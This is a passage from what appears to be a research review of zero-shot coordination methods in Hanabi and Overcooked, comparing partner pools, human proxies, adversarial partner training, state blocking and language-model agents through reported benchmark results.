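The high entropy bonus gives the best score when agents from different training runs are paired, but the worst with the human-trained bots. With those bots, it scores two points below plain self-play, which could be chance because the plain agents' average has a standard error of 1.54. It also scores eight points below level 4 of off-belief learning, a gap too large to be chance. The two kinds of off-belief agent differ in both level and underlying learning method, so the table does not show which difference matters.

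*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) trains an agent on text descriptions of the game so that one network can play with different numbers of players.

### Selecting partners by their best responses

*ZSC-Eval* (2023) selects test partners in Overcooked by how much their best responses differ, the same idea that BRDiv uses for training partners. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train many candidate partners, rewarding each one for a different mix of events in the kitchen.
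2. Train a best response to each candidate.
3. Keep a set of candidates whose best responses behave as differently as possible.
4. Test an agent with each partner in the set, and compare its score with that of the partner's own best response.

The comparison in the last step adjusts for the partner's skill. If an agent delivers six dishes with a weak partner, and the best response to that partner also delivers six, the agent has done as well as possible, but if the best response to a partner delivers twelve, six is only half of what was possible.

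Testing with these partners ranks training methods in much the same order as testing with people. For five methods, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 in one kitchen and 1.00 in another, the closest match among the sets of partners compared. A correlation of 0.90 here means that the rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. A random ranking would match at least that well about 4% of the time (5 of 120 possible orders).

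This is good evidence about the ranking of those five methods, but it does not show that the partners resemble people in other ways. Gessler and colleagues found few alternative conventions in most of the original Overcooked kitchens, so the agreement may not extend to a game like Hanabi.

### Imitating people in Hanabi

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge tests agents with imitations of human players, called human proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues built two proxies for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player Hanabi, using 147,621 games from an online site whose players follow the published H-group conventions.

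Researchers first trained a network to predict a player's next move from everything that player had seen and done. Networks trained only to imitate players struggle in situations missing from the game records they learned from. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player imitators scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player imitators scored zero in 76% and 66%.

Dizdarević and colleagues then continued training by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitator:

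*L* = (1 − λ) *L*_PPO + λ *D*(π_imitator ‖ π_proxy)

*L*_PPO is the ordinary self-play loss and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. All four proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games with copies of themselves, and the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points.

The penalty keeps the agents close to human conventions. In three-player games with two proxies as teammates, an imitator averaged 18.92 points, while an agent that had continued training without the penalty averaged 6.93. That agent was still improving when training ended, so part of its low score may reflect lack of skill.

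The two-player proxies predicted 63% of the moves in human games kept out of training, down from 66% and 71% before the self-play stage. They also hinted about as often as people did and knew a similar amount about the cards they played. These two traits are weak evidence because, like the MAP-Elites grid, they do not capture what a hint means. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between the proxies and live human players to future work.

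The proxies run on a server, and researchers must register an experiment in advance to receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The server hides any cards the tested agent should not see, and the results go on a public leaderboard. Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 of the human games. These restrictions address the problem that Canaan and colleagues raised, because researchers can repeat the test but cannot easily tune their agents to the partners. However, outsiders cannot inspect the proxies to find out why an agent failed.

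The table gives the first results. Prediction loss measures how badly an agent predicts human moves, so lower is better.

| Method | Two-player mean | Two-player median | Three-player mean | Two-player prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | Not tested | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
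| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
| Imitation, then penalised self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
| PPO self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | Not tested |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0.86 |

Off-belief learning came first in the two-player game without any human data. The imitator trained on the released games predicted people best but scored worst, so predicting human moves is a different skill from playing well with people. More data helped considerably, and a best response to an imitator trained on the full collection, which other researchers cannot use, averaged 22.59 with two players.

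Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play have almost the same mean score but fail in different ways. Half of Other-Play's games scored 19 or more, so the other half must have averaged less than 9. This difference would matter to a designer who can tolerate mediocre scores but not very low ones.

Some of the comparisons are uneven. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games with each prompt, and several of the other baselines came from a single training run. The agents trained by plain self-play, by Other-Play, or as a best response to an imitator also had no memory of earlier moves, which is a serious handicap in Hanabi.

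### What imitations and generated partners each miss

Recorded games contain conventions that current methods of generating partners may never find, such as a hint about one card that tells the partner to play another. They also show how often players use each convention, at least in the community that produced the records. Cross-play minimisation lacks this information when it ignores how likely an agent is to meet a given partner.

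But the proxies represent one community of skilled players, whose two-player games averaged 23.09 points. Casual players and other communities may play quite differently. A human partner might also learn from one game to the next, whereas the proxies react only to moves in the current game.

Records of people playing with people may also be a poor guide to how they play with machines. Fukushima and colleagues studied 15,472 plays that people made with one of three AI partners. Judged only by literal hints and visible cards, the plays were about equally risky with each partner, and 38% to 41% should have failed. In fact, 14.4% failed with the partner that gave the most useful hints, compared with 34.4% with the partner that gave the least useful ones. The success of a person's play therefore depends partly on the partner, and a model trained to imitate games between people has no examples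 of how they respond to an unfamiliar machine.

Generated partners can follow conventions that nobody has recorded, as the adversaries to Clone Bot seem to. Researchers can also generate partners for a game that nobody plays yet, and can make them differ from a known agent of their choice. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* objects that a varied pool of partners kept out of training may still be unlike anyone the agent will meet.

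### Language models with partners unlike themselves

In that paper, a hybrid of a language model and self-play scored highest with both kinds of bot. GPT-6 Astra first writes a Hanabi program using a guide to the H-group conventions. A neural network then trains by self-play, with an extra loss that encourages it to choose the same moves as the program. The hybrid averaged 21.75 points with the human-trained bots and 21.97 with Will-Hanabi, more than Will-Hanabi scores with itself. Hybrids based on programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 20.98 and 21.69.

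The hybrids also averaged about 24 with copies of themselves and with other runs, whereas the original programs scored between 20 and 22 in both cases. The paper suggests that programs have trouble tracking what a long history of moves implies, and that a network can learn to do this from billions of practice moves.

These results are strong evidence that an agent can follow a published convention with an unfamiliar partner. They are weaker evidence that it can handle an unknown convention, because the hybrids learned from a guide to the same family of conventions that both kinds of bot follow. Claude Fable 5.1's programs did well even without the guide. The model's notes show that it sometimes prepared for unfamiliar partners by writing alternative partners and testing its program with them, which resembles the methods in this field.

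In the newer experiments, the hybrids scored 21.75, about two points more than the 19.70 averaged by off-belief agents from the same level. The 21.04 for off-belief learning on the earlier leaderboard is not directly comparable with these scores, since the bots' own self-play average was 22.76 there and 23.80 in the newer experiments.

Earlier language models that chose each move directly were much weaker. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of o4-mini that included one copy of Grok-3-mini. All-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9 points, all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. In the five-player game, one copy of Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. Agents trained by ordinary self-play usually score very poorly in mixed teams, but these models may have had fewer private conventions that could conflict.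 The teams also kept their points after losing all their lives, which makes failures look milder, and they played only ten games for each team size.

Language models can still follow conflicting conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested models in a smaller version of Hanabi and traced most failures to mismatched assumptions. Often the player receiving a hint assumed every hinted card would eventually be playable, but the player giving it did not. In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 interpreted it as a dog. Each called its choice natural, although removing the barrier would have guaranteed 5 points.

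### What a pool has to document

A partner pool should come with a record of each partner's skill, including its score with itself and with the best known response. The share of games that end in zero is also useful because, as the Other-Play results show, an average can hide frequent zeros.

The rate of sabotage matters because saboteurs shrink the difference between good and bad agents' scores. If half of the games in the first invented pool are with saboteurs that always reduce the score to zero, X's average falls from 17.2 to 8.6 and Y's from 14 to 7, so the difference between them halves. For Hanabi, Cui and colleagues' count of how often agents play cards they know are unplayable partially measures the rate of sabotage.

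Near-duplicate partners can change which agent ranks first. In the same pool without saboteurs, X leads Y by 17.2 to 14 if every partner counts equally, but if each convention counts equally, X averages (20 + 6) / 2 = 13 and loses. Publishing the score of every pair of partners would let readers identify near-duplicates and recalculate the result with other weights.

A partner pool's resemblance to people is its hardest property to document. One partial measure compares how often plays fail with how often they would be expected to fail given only the literal content of the hints. Fukushima and colleagues found that plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than expected in games between people, but 0.6 points more often among seven rule-based agents. A pool of such agents would hardly test whether a player can read meaning beyond a hint's literal content. A more direct check is to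 have people play with the agents being tested and compare the resulting rankings with those from the pool. *ZSC-Eval* does this in Overcooked.

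## Does training with diverse or adversarial partners help?

There is fairly consistent evidence that training with varied partners helps an agent play with programs it has never met. Trajectory Diversity raised Hanabi cross-play scores by 0.43 points, agents trained with L-BRDiv's pools scored best with hand-written partners in three of four games, and rational policy gradient produced agents that still scored well under attack. The evidence that such training helps agents play with people is thinner and comes mostly from short games of Overcooked.

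### Variety or skill?

Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent on the eight conventions that CoMeDi had found in each kitchen. Training minimised

*L* = −*J*(π, π) − (λ / 8) Σ E[log π(*a* | *o*)]

The first term rewards the agent for scoring well with a copy of itself. The second, summed over the eight conventions, rewards it for choosing the action *a* that a convention's players chose after observing *o*. The agent therefore imitates the conventions but never practises with the players that follow them.

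Sarkar and colleagues tested this agent with two unfamiliar programs, one from population-based training and one trained with the help of human data. In two kitchens, the results separate variety from skill:

| Kitchen | Agent | With a copy | With the population-trained program | With the program that used human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | Self-play | 5.72 | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Counter Circuit | CoMeDi | 3.83 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
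| Forced Coordination | Self-play | 5.98 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Forced Coordination | CoMeDi | 4.67 | 0.37 | 1.56 |

The self-play agent performed better than CoMeDi when paired with a copy of itself but worse when paired with either program, so CoMeDi's advantage here cannot come from skill alone. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, however, the self-play agent did better with the program that used human data, delivering 4.52 dishes to CoMeDi's 2.94. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to conventions that happened to match.

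### CoMeDi with human players

In the human study, 25 people recruited online each played 20 rounds of 40 seconds. In each of two kitchens, they played two rounds alone and two with each of four agents, in random order. The table shows how many dishes each agent delivered when paired with a copy of itself and when paired with people.

| Agent | Cramped Room, with a copy | Cramped Room, with people | Coordination Ring, with a copy | Coordination Ring, with people |
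|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 5.52 | 4.72 | 5.36 | 3.68 |
| Plain cross-play minimisation | 4.68 | 4.28 | 3.06 | 2.48 |
| ADAP | 2.75 | 3.36 | 1.90 | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 4.36 | 3.68 | 3.47 | 2.08 |

CoMeDi outperformed all three rivals with human partners in both kitchens, and the differences were statistically significant. But in the Cramped Room, the agents ranked in the same order with people as with copies of themselves, so skill could explain the whole ranking.

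The Coordination Ring gives better evidence that variety helps. The self-play agent was second best with its copy but worst with people, behind CoMeDi and the two other agents trained on pools. But skill also mattered. The self-play agent's score fell by 40% when a person replaced its copy. If CoMeDi's score had fallen by the same proportion, CoMeDi would have delivered about 3.2 dishes with people. By this rough estimate, skill accounts for 1.1 of the 1.6 dishes by which CoMeDi beat self-play.

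Some of that skill may have been luck. Every convention in CoMeDi's pool scored at least 4.92 with itself in this kitchen, including the first, which came from ordinary self-play. The self-play agent in the study scored only 3.47, so a better run of the same method might have been a stronger baseline. Because the study used only one agent per method, its significance tests show that people did better with this particular CoMeDi agent, not that another training run would give the same result.

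Sarkar and colleagues conclude that CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance, because people in the Coordination Ring delivered 0.43 more dishes with it than the 3.25 delivered with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). But the expert's score came from a separate group of eight people, who played with the expert in person after playing with all the AI agents, so the difference could partly reflect the players or the setting. In the Cramped Room, even the agent from plain cross-play minimisation did significantly better than the expert, which suggests that outperforming this one expert was not very difficult.

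Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate which of the eight conventions each situation belonged to, and applied it to 5,000 situations from CoMeDi's games with people. In the Coordination Ring, 2,349 of these clearly matched one convention. Half of the matches were with the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, and 20 of the 25 players followed it more than any other. Three players mostly followed the eighth and two the third, but nobody kept to a single convention throughout. For example, one player's situations matched the eighth convention 65% of the time and the first 27%.

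In the Cramped Room, by contrast, only 5% of the clear matches were with the first convention. Sixteen players mostly followed the fifth, eight the second and one the sixth. So the conventions that self-play had missed were useful to most players in one kitchen and to a minority in the other. But the agent helped create all of these situations, so the classifier describes what each team did rather than what the person would have preferred.

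CoMeDi's agent has no memory, so it responds only to the current state of the kitchen and can't take into account that its partner has been walking clockwise for the past 20 seconds. One player wrote that they and the AI sometimes got into a flow, which the AI then broke. Imitation also leaves agents unprepared for some situations. In the Cramped Room, some agents picked up an onion and waited for the person to fetch a plate. If the person didn't, the agent stood still, because no convention in the pool had produced that situation.

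### Hard partners made to order

A fixed pool may contain many partners that an agent already plays well with. Several newer methods instead search for partners that the agent currently scores poorly with. This restores the old incentive for sabotage, because any agent will score poorly with a partner that ruins every game.

ROTATE, the method from Wang and colleagues that trains an agent and its teammates in turn, keeps all the earlier teammates in its pool. Each new teammate maximises the agent's regret, or shortfall against a best response. A teammate could raise this shortfall by being useless to the agent, so Wang and colleagues add a reward for competence, λ times the teammate's score with its best response. They prove that the resulting teammate ρ satisfies

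*J*(BR(ρ), ρ) ≥ (λ *R*_max + *R*_min) / (λ + 1)

*R*_max is the highest score that any teammate can reach with its best response, and *R*_min is the lowest score that any teammate can produce with the current agent. If *R*_max is 10 dishes and *R*_min is 0, λ = 1 guarantees a teammate that can reach at least five dishes, and λ = 4 guarantees one that can reach at least eight.

This bound still permits a teammate that cooperates only with its best response. Suppose an honest teammate and a saboteur can each make five dishes with their best responses. The agent makes two dishes with the honest teammate. It makes none with the saboteur, which stops working as soon as the agent does something the saboteur's best response would not. With λ = 1, the honest teammate scores (5 − 2) + 5 = 8, while the saboteur scores (5 − 0) + 5 = 10.

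Wang and colleagues therefore also measure regret from states in the middle of the game. For example, from a state that the agent reached by doing something unexpected, a best response could still make four dishes with the honest teammate, but the agent makes one, so the honest teammate earns (4 − 1) + 4 = 7. Nobody can make any dishes with the saboteur from that state, so it earns (0 − 0) + 0 = 0. Sabotage is rewarded only if someone else could have done better from the same state, which is impossible when the teammate has stopped working.

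ROTATE clearly outscored the methods that Wang and colleagues compared it with in Overcooked and Level-Based Foraging.

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) let an adversary choose how often the agent meets each partner, so the agent prepares for the worst mixture of partners rather than an assumed one. In cooking tasks, this agent was more robust than agents trained by self-play, by fictitious play or as a best response. The approach suits designers who don't know which partners to expect, but protecting against a mixture that never occurs can lower average performance.

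### Searching a model of partners

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, restrict the adversary in another way. Their method, GOAT, lets the adversary select a partner but not train one. The partner comes from a generative model, a neural network that has learned to reproduce many styles of play.

The model learned from 100,000 recorded games between agents in a Maximum Entropy Population (MEP), a pool whose members earn a bonus for varied actions. It represents each style of play by a code of 16 numbers. Once the model has learned to turn codes into partners, Chaudhary and colleagues freeze it and repeat these steps:

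1. Draw a random code and let the adversary change it.
2. Turn the code into a partner.
3. Have the partner play with a copy of itself and then with the learning agent.
4. Subtract the second score from the first to estimate the agent's regret.
5. Train the adversary to raise this regret and the agent to score higher.

A partner that never does anything scores zero with its own copy, so it produces no regret and the adversary has no reason to choose it. A saboteur that uses a handshake to recognize its own copy would produce a lot of regret, so the protection against handshakes comes from the recorded games. Because MEP does not reward agents for failing with each other, its agents have no incentive to develop handshakes, and the model has none to copy. A model trained on games from a pool of saboteurs would not provide this protection.

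One of Chaudhary and colleagues' experiments suggests that the frozen model can produce invalid or uncooperative partners, although they write that it cannot. When the adversary's only goal was to minimise the score, it kept returning to one small group of codes, including one for a partner that stood still in a corner. When its goal was to maximise regret, it exploited one group of codes until the agent had presumably adapted, and then found another. Agents trained with the regret-maximising adversary also scored higher with a partner that imitated human play.

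Forty people then played with GOAT's agents and agents from five other methods. GAMMA is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of model and the same MEP pool, and differs from GOAT mainly in how it selects partners, picking its codes at random. In a kitchen where cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes, GOAT's agents scored 38% higher than the previous best method, which is good evidence that the choice of partners matters. In the Counter Circuit, GOAT did not differ significantly from GAMMA or from an agent trained with the MEP pool itself. Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that all three were close to the best possible score there.

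The published p-values look too small. One is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which 40 people playing a few rounds each could hardly produce. The tests may have counted parts of the same game as independent results.

### Partners that can also adapt

The methods so far mostly prepare an agent for partners with a fixed way of playing, and the best response to such a partner is to follow it. *ConventionPlay* argues that an agent trained this way learns the wrong response to partners who could change. For example, if both players prefer the better of two restaurants but each is willing to follow the other, an agent that always follows may end up at the worse one.

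Training has three levels. Agents at the first level each follow one convention. The second level consists of followers, each trained with only some of those conventions, so one might be able to adopt convention B or C but never A. The final agent trains with both groups. It learns to try the most valuable convention first and switch to a less valuable one if its partner doesn't follow.

*ConventionPlay* tests this in a repeated matrix game, a rendezvous game and Task-Relay, in which two agents build an object by applying tools in one of several orders. The table gives normalised scores for the versions of these games in which each convention has a different value.

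| Game | Fixed partners: best other method | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best other method | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The gap in Task-Relay comes from a deadlock in which two adaptable agents each wait for the other to commit. But probing delays coordination with a stubborn partner. In the matrix game, ConventionPlay's agent took three to six moves to match one, while most other agents took one to three. The paper reports a 0–5% loss with fixed partners. The loss was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 there, and the best rival scored 81.3.

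These results come from the longer version of *ConventionPlay*, which revises a May 2026 workshop version. The workshop version used two games and three training runs per method, and reported no loss with fixed partners. It chose each follower's training partners by their self-play scores, which cannot distinguish two conventions of equal value. The longer version uses three games and five runs, and groups partners by their cross-play scores instead, though someone still has to choose the number of groups.

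Grouping partners by convention can also help balance training. Some conventions are easier to discover than others, so a pool can contain many partners who follow one convention and few who follow another. When training drew a convention first and then a partner who follows it, scores with an evenly mixed set of test partners rose by up to 40%. How often each partner appears in training can therefore matter, as well as which partners are in the pool.

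The adaptable test partners resemble the followers that ConventionPlay trains with. Most came from applying the same procedure to a separate set of conventions, and the rest were hand-written programs that also accept only some conventions. The experiments included no people, so they do not show how often a human would follow an agent's lead.

### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that researchers should vary the training environment rather than the partners. Their agents train only with copies of themselves, but in a new environment each game. A habit such as "I go up and you go down" stops working when the goals move, so the agents have to learn something more general.

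Jha and colleagues first tested this in a small grid game. Two agents start on opposite sides, lose 1 point each step, and earn 3 points for each step they occupy different goal squares. In the fixed version, the goals are equally far from both agents, so separately trained pairs can settle on opposite plans. The researchers trained agents on random positions that excluded this version, then used it to test pairs of agents from different training runs. These pairs reached 0.931 of the maximum score, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner. Agents trained on the fixed version, by self-play or by Fictitious Co-Play, did significantly worse, both there and in 100 new layouts.

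Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. They trained every method for 3 billion steps, so training budget does not explain the difference between methods. When paired with people, their agents scored higher than agents from population-based training, and players rated them above the agents from every other method.

This argument may not fully apply to Hanabi. Jha and colleagues define a new environment as a new starting state under the same rules and rewards. By that definition, every shuffle of the Hanabi deck creates one, yet self-play agents still develop private codes, because a code such as "red means play" works with every deck. Other-Play disrupts such codes by giving the two players different labels in the same game rather than changing the starting state.

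Varied environments should therefore help most when agents fail because they meet unfamiliar situations, which Gessler and colleagues found was the main problem in the original Overcooked kitchens. When agents fail because a signal has no natural meaning, they need something that differs between the players.

### Blocking states

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefits of varied environments without building new ones. They train partners in the original kitchen but penalise them for coming close to a randomly chosen state, such as a cook standing in one corner. The partners still have to deliver dishes, so they find another route or another division of labour. The main agent, which has no such penalty, trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself.

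This procedure never rewards a partner for failing with anyone, so it creates no incentive to sabotage. But a partner may be unable to do its job if the blocked state is essential, such as picking up a plate. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much blocking each state *s* lowers the expected score, Δ*V*(*s*), and choose states to block with probability proportional to exp(−β Δ*V*(*s*)). Training starts with β = 0, which makes all states equally likely, and raises it to 1. At β = 1, a state that lowers the expected score by 2 points when blocked is about 4.5 times less likely to be chosen than one that lowers it by half a point.

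These are the average scores when agents from separate runs of the same method play together:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Varied kitchens | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Fictitious Co-Play beat training in varied kitchens in three of the four kitchens, using 30 million training steps while the varied-kitchen method used 3 billion. This is the best evidence against the claim that varied environments matter more than varied partners, but the comparison was not quite even. An agent trained in varied kitchens has to cook in all of them, while each of the other agents specialised in one. Kang and colleagues also tuned their method separately for each environment and used the official implementations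 of the rival methods.

The advantage of state blocking was larger in a game where four agents must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and separately trained agents tend to choose different ones. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 in cross-play. In cross-play, Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 and state blocking scored 957.

When Kang and colleagues removed the blocked partners from training, the cross-play score in the Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38, close to that of plain self-play. The partners were therefore essential, but not necessarily because they followed different conventions. They may have helped by exposing the agent to unfamiliar states, since a cook who avoids one corner leads its partner into such states. Gessler and colleagues more than doubled the cross-play score in the same kitchen just by adding unfamiliar starting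 states.

In games with 40 people, state blocking had the highest score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per dish of the methods tested. Its top score in the Counter Circuit casts some doubt on Chaudhary and colleagues' suggestion that GAMMA was already near the limit there.

### Rewarding teamwork

Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that a varied pool of training partners is not enough when a task rarely gives any reward. In their Pipeline kitchen, cooks must pass an onion along a chain before it reaches a pot. A pool may contain many different agents, none of which has learned to do this well.

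The method keeps MEP's bonus for unusual actions and adds a bonus for influence, which an agent earns when its action makes a teammate more likely to take a useful follow-up action within the next few steps. For example, suppose a teammate would pick up an onion in 30% of similar situations, but in 70% of those where the agent has just put one within reach. Putting the onion there then earns the agent a bonus of 0.4.

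A second network then learns to recognise which team in the pool a game resembles. If *p*(*m*) is the estimated probability that the recent moves came from team *m*, and *S*(*m*) is that team's normalised score, the quality of the current play is

*Q* = Σ *p*(*m*) *S*(*m*)

The final agent earns a bonus whenever *Q* rises. Suppose the pool has a weak team that scores 0.2 and a strong one that scores 1. If the probability of the strong team rises from 25% to 75%, *Q* rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.4. The agent therefore learns to steer its team towards a good way of working, as ConventionPlay's agent does, but here the reward for steering is explicit.

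Sheng and Paleja tested the new agent with 30 people. Ten each played alone with the AI, and the other 20 formed ten teams of two people and one AI. In the two-player Pipeline kitchen, the agent averaged 251 points, compared with 217 for MEP and 174 for GAMMA. In the three-player version of Forced Coordination, it averaged 479, compared with 435 for MEP and 423 for GAMMA. These differences were statistically significant, but those in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size were not. The game waited for everyone to move before each step, which removed the time pressure of normal Overcooked.

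In simulated games in the two-player Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where an onion source is close to the pot, ordinary self-play scored 801 and the new method scored 776. This fits Sheng and Paleja's view that the extra rewards help mainly when agents are unlikely to discover teamwork on their own. The rewards do not completely solve that problem, because all the learned agents scored below a simple hand-designed strategy in the three-player Pipeline kitchen.

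### Partners, practice or adaptation?

Few of these experiments change only one thing. The comparison between GOAT and GAMMA and the experiment that removes blocked partners come close. Both support the idea that training with better partners produces a better agent, at least in some kitchens. The CoMeDi study is weaker evidence because its agent was also better at the cooking task than the agents it was compared with.

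What an agent practises generally matters more than how long it trains. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, agents trained in varied kitchens had 100 times as many training steps as those trained by Fictitious Co-Play but did worse in most kitchens. Self-play repeats the same few situations, while a varied pool of partners, a blocked state or a new kitchen adds others. Overcooked scores alone rarely show whether an agent has learned new conventions or only become less fragile.

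Giving an agent memory and practice with partners can raise its score as much as a better pool does, but it doesn't do so reliably. *ConventionPlay* keeps the method of generating partners the same and compares CoMeDi's original agent, which imitates its pool, with one that has a memory and learns a best response to the pool. With fixed partners in the rendezvous game, the second agent scored 14 to 21 points higher, depending on how much the landmarks differed in value. In the matrix game, the two agents' scores differed by about one point. In the version of Task-Relay where all conventions have the same value, the second agent scored 38, compared with 63 for the original.
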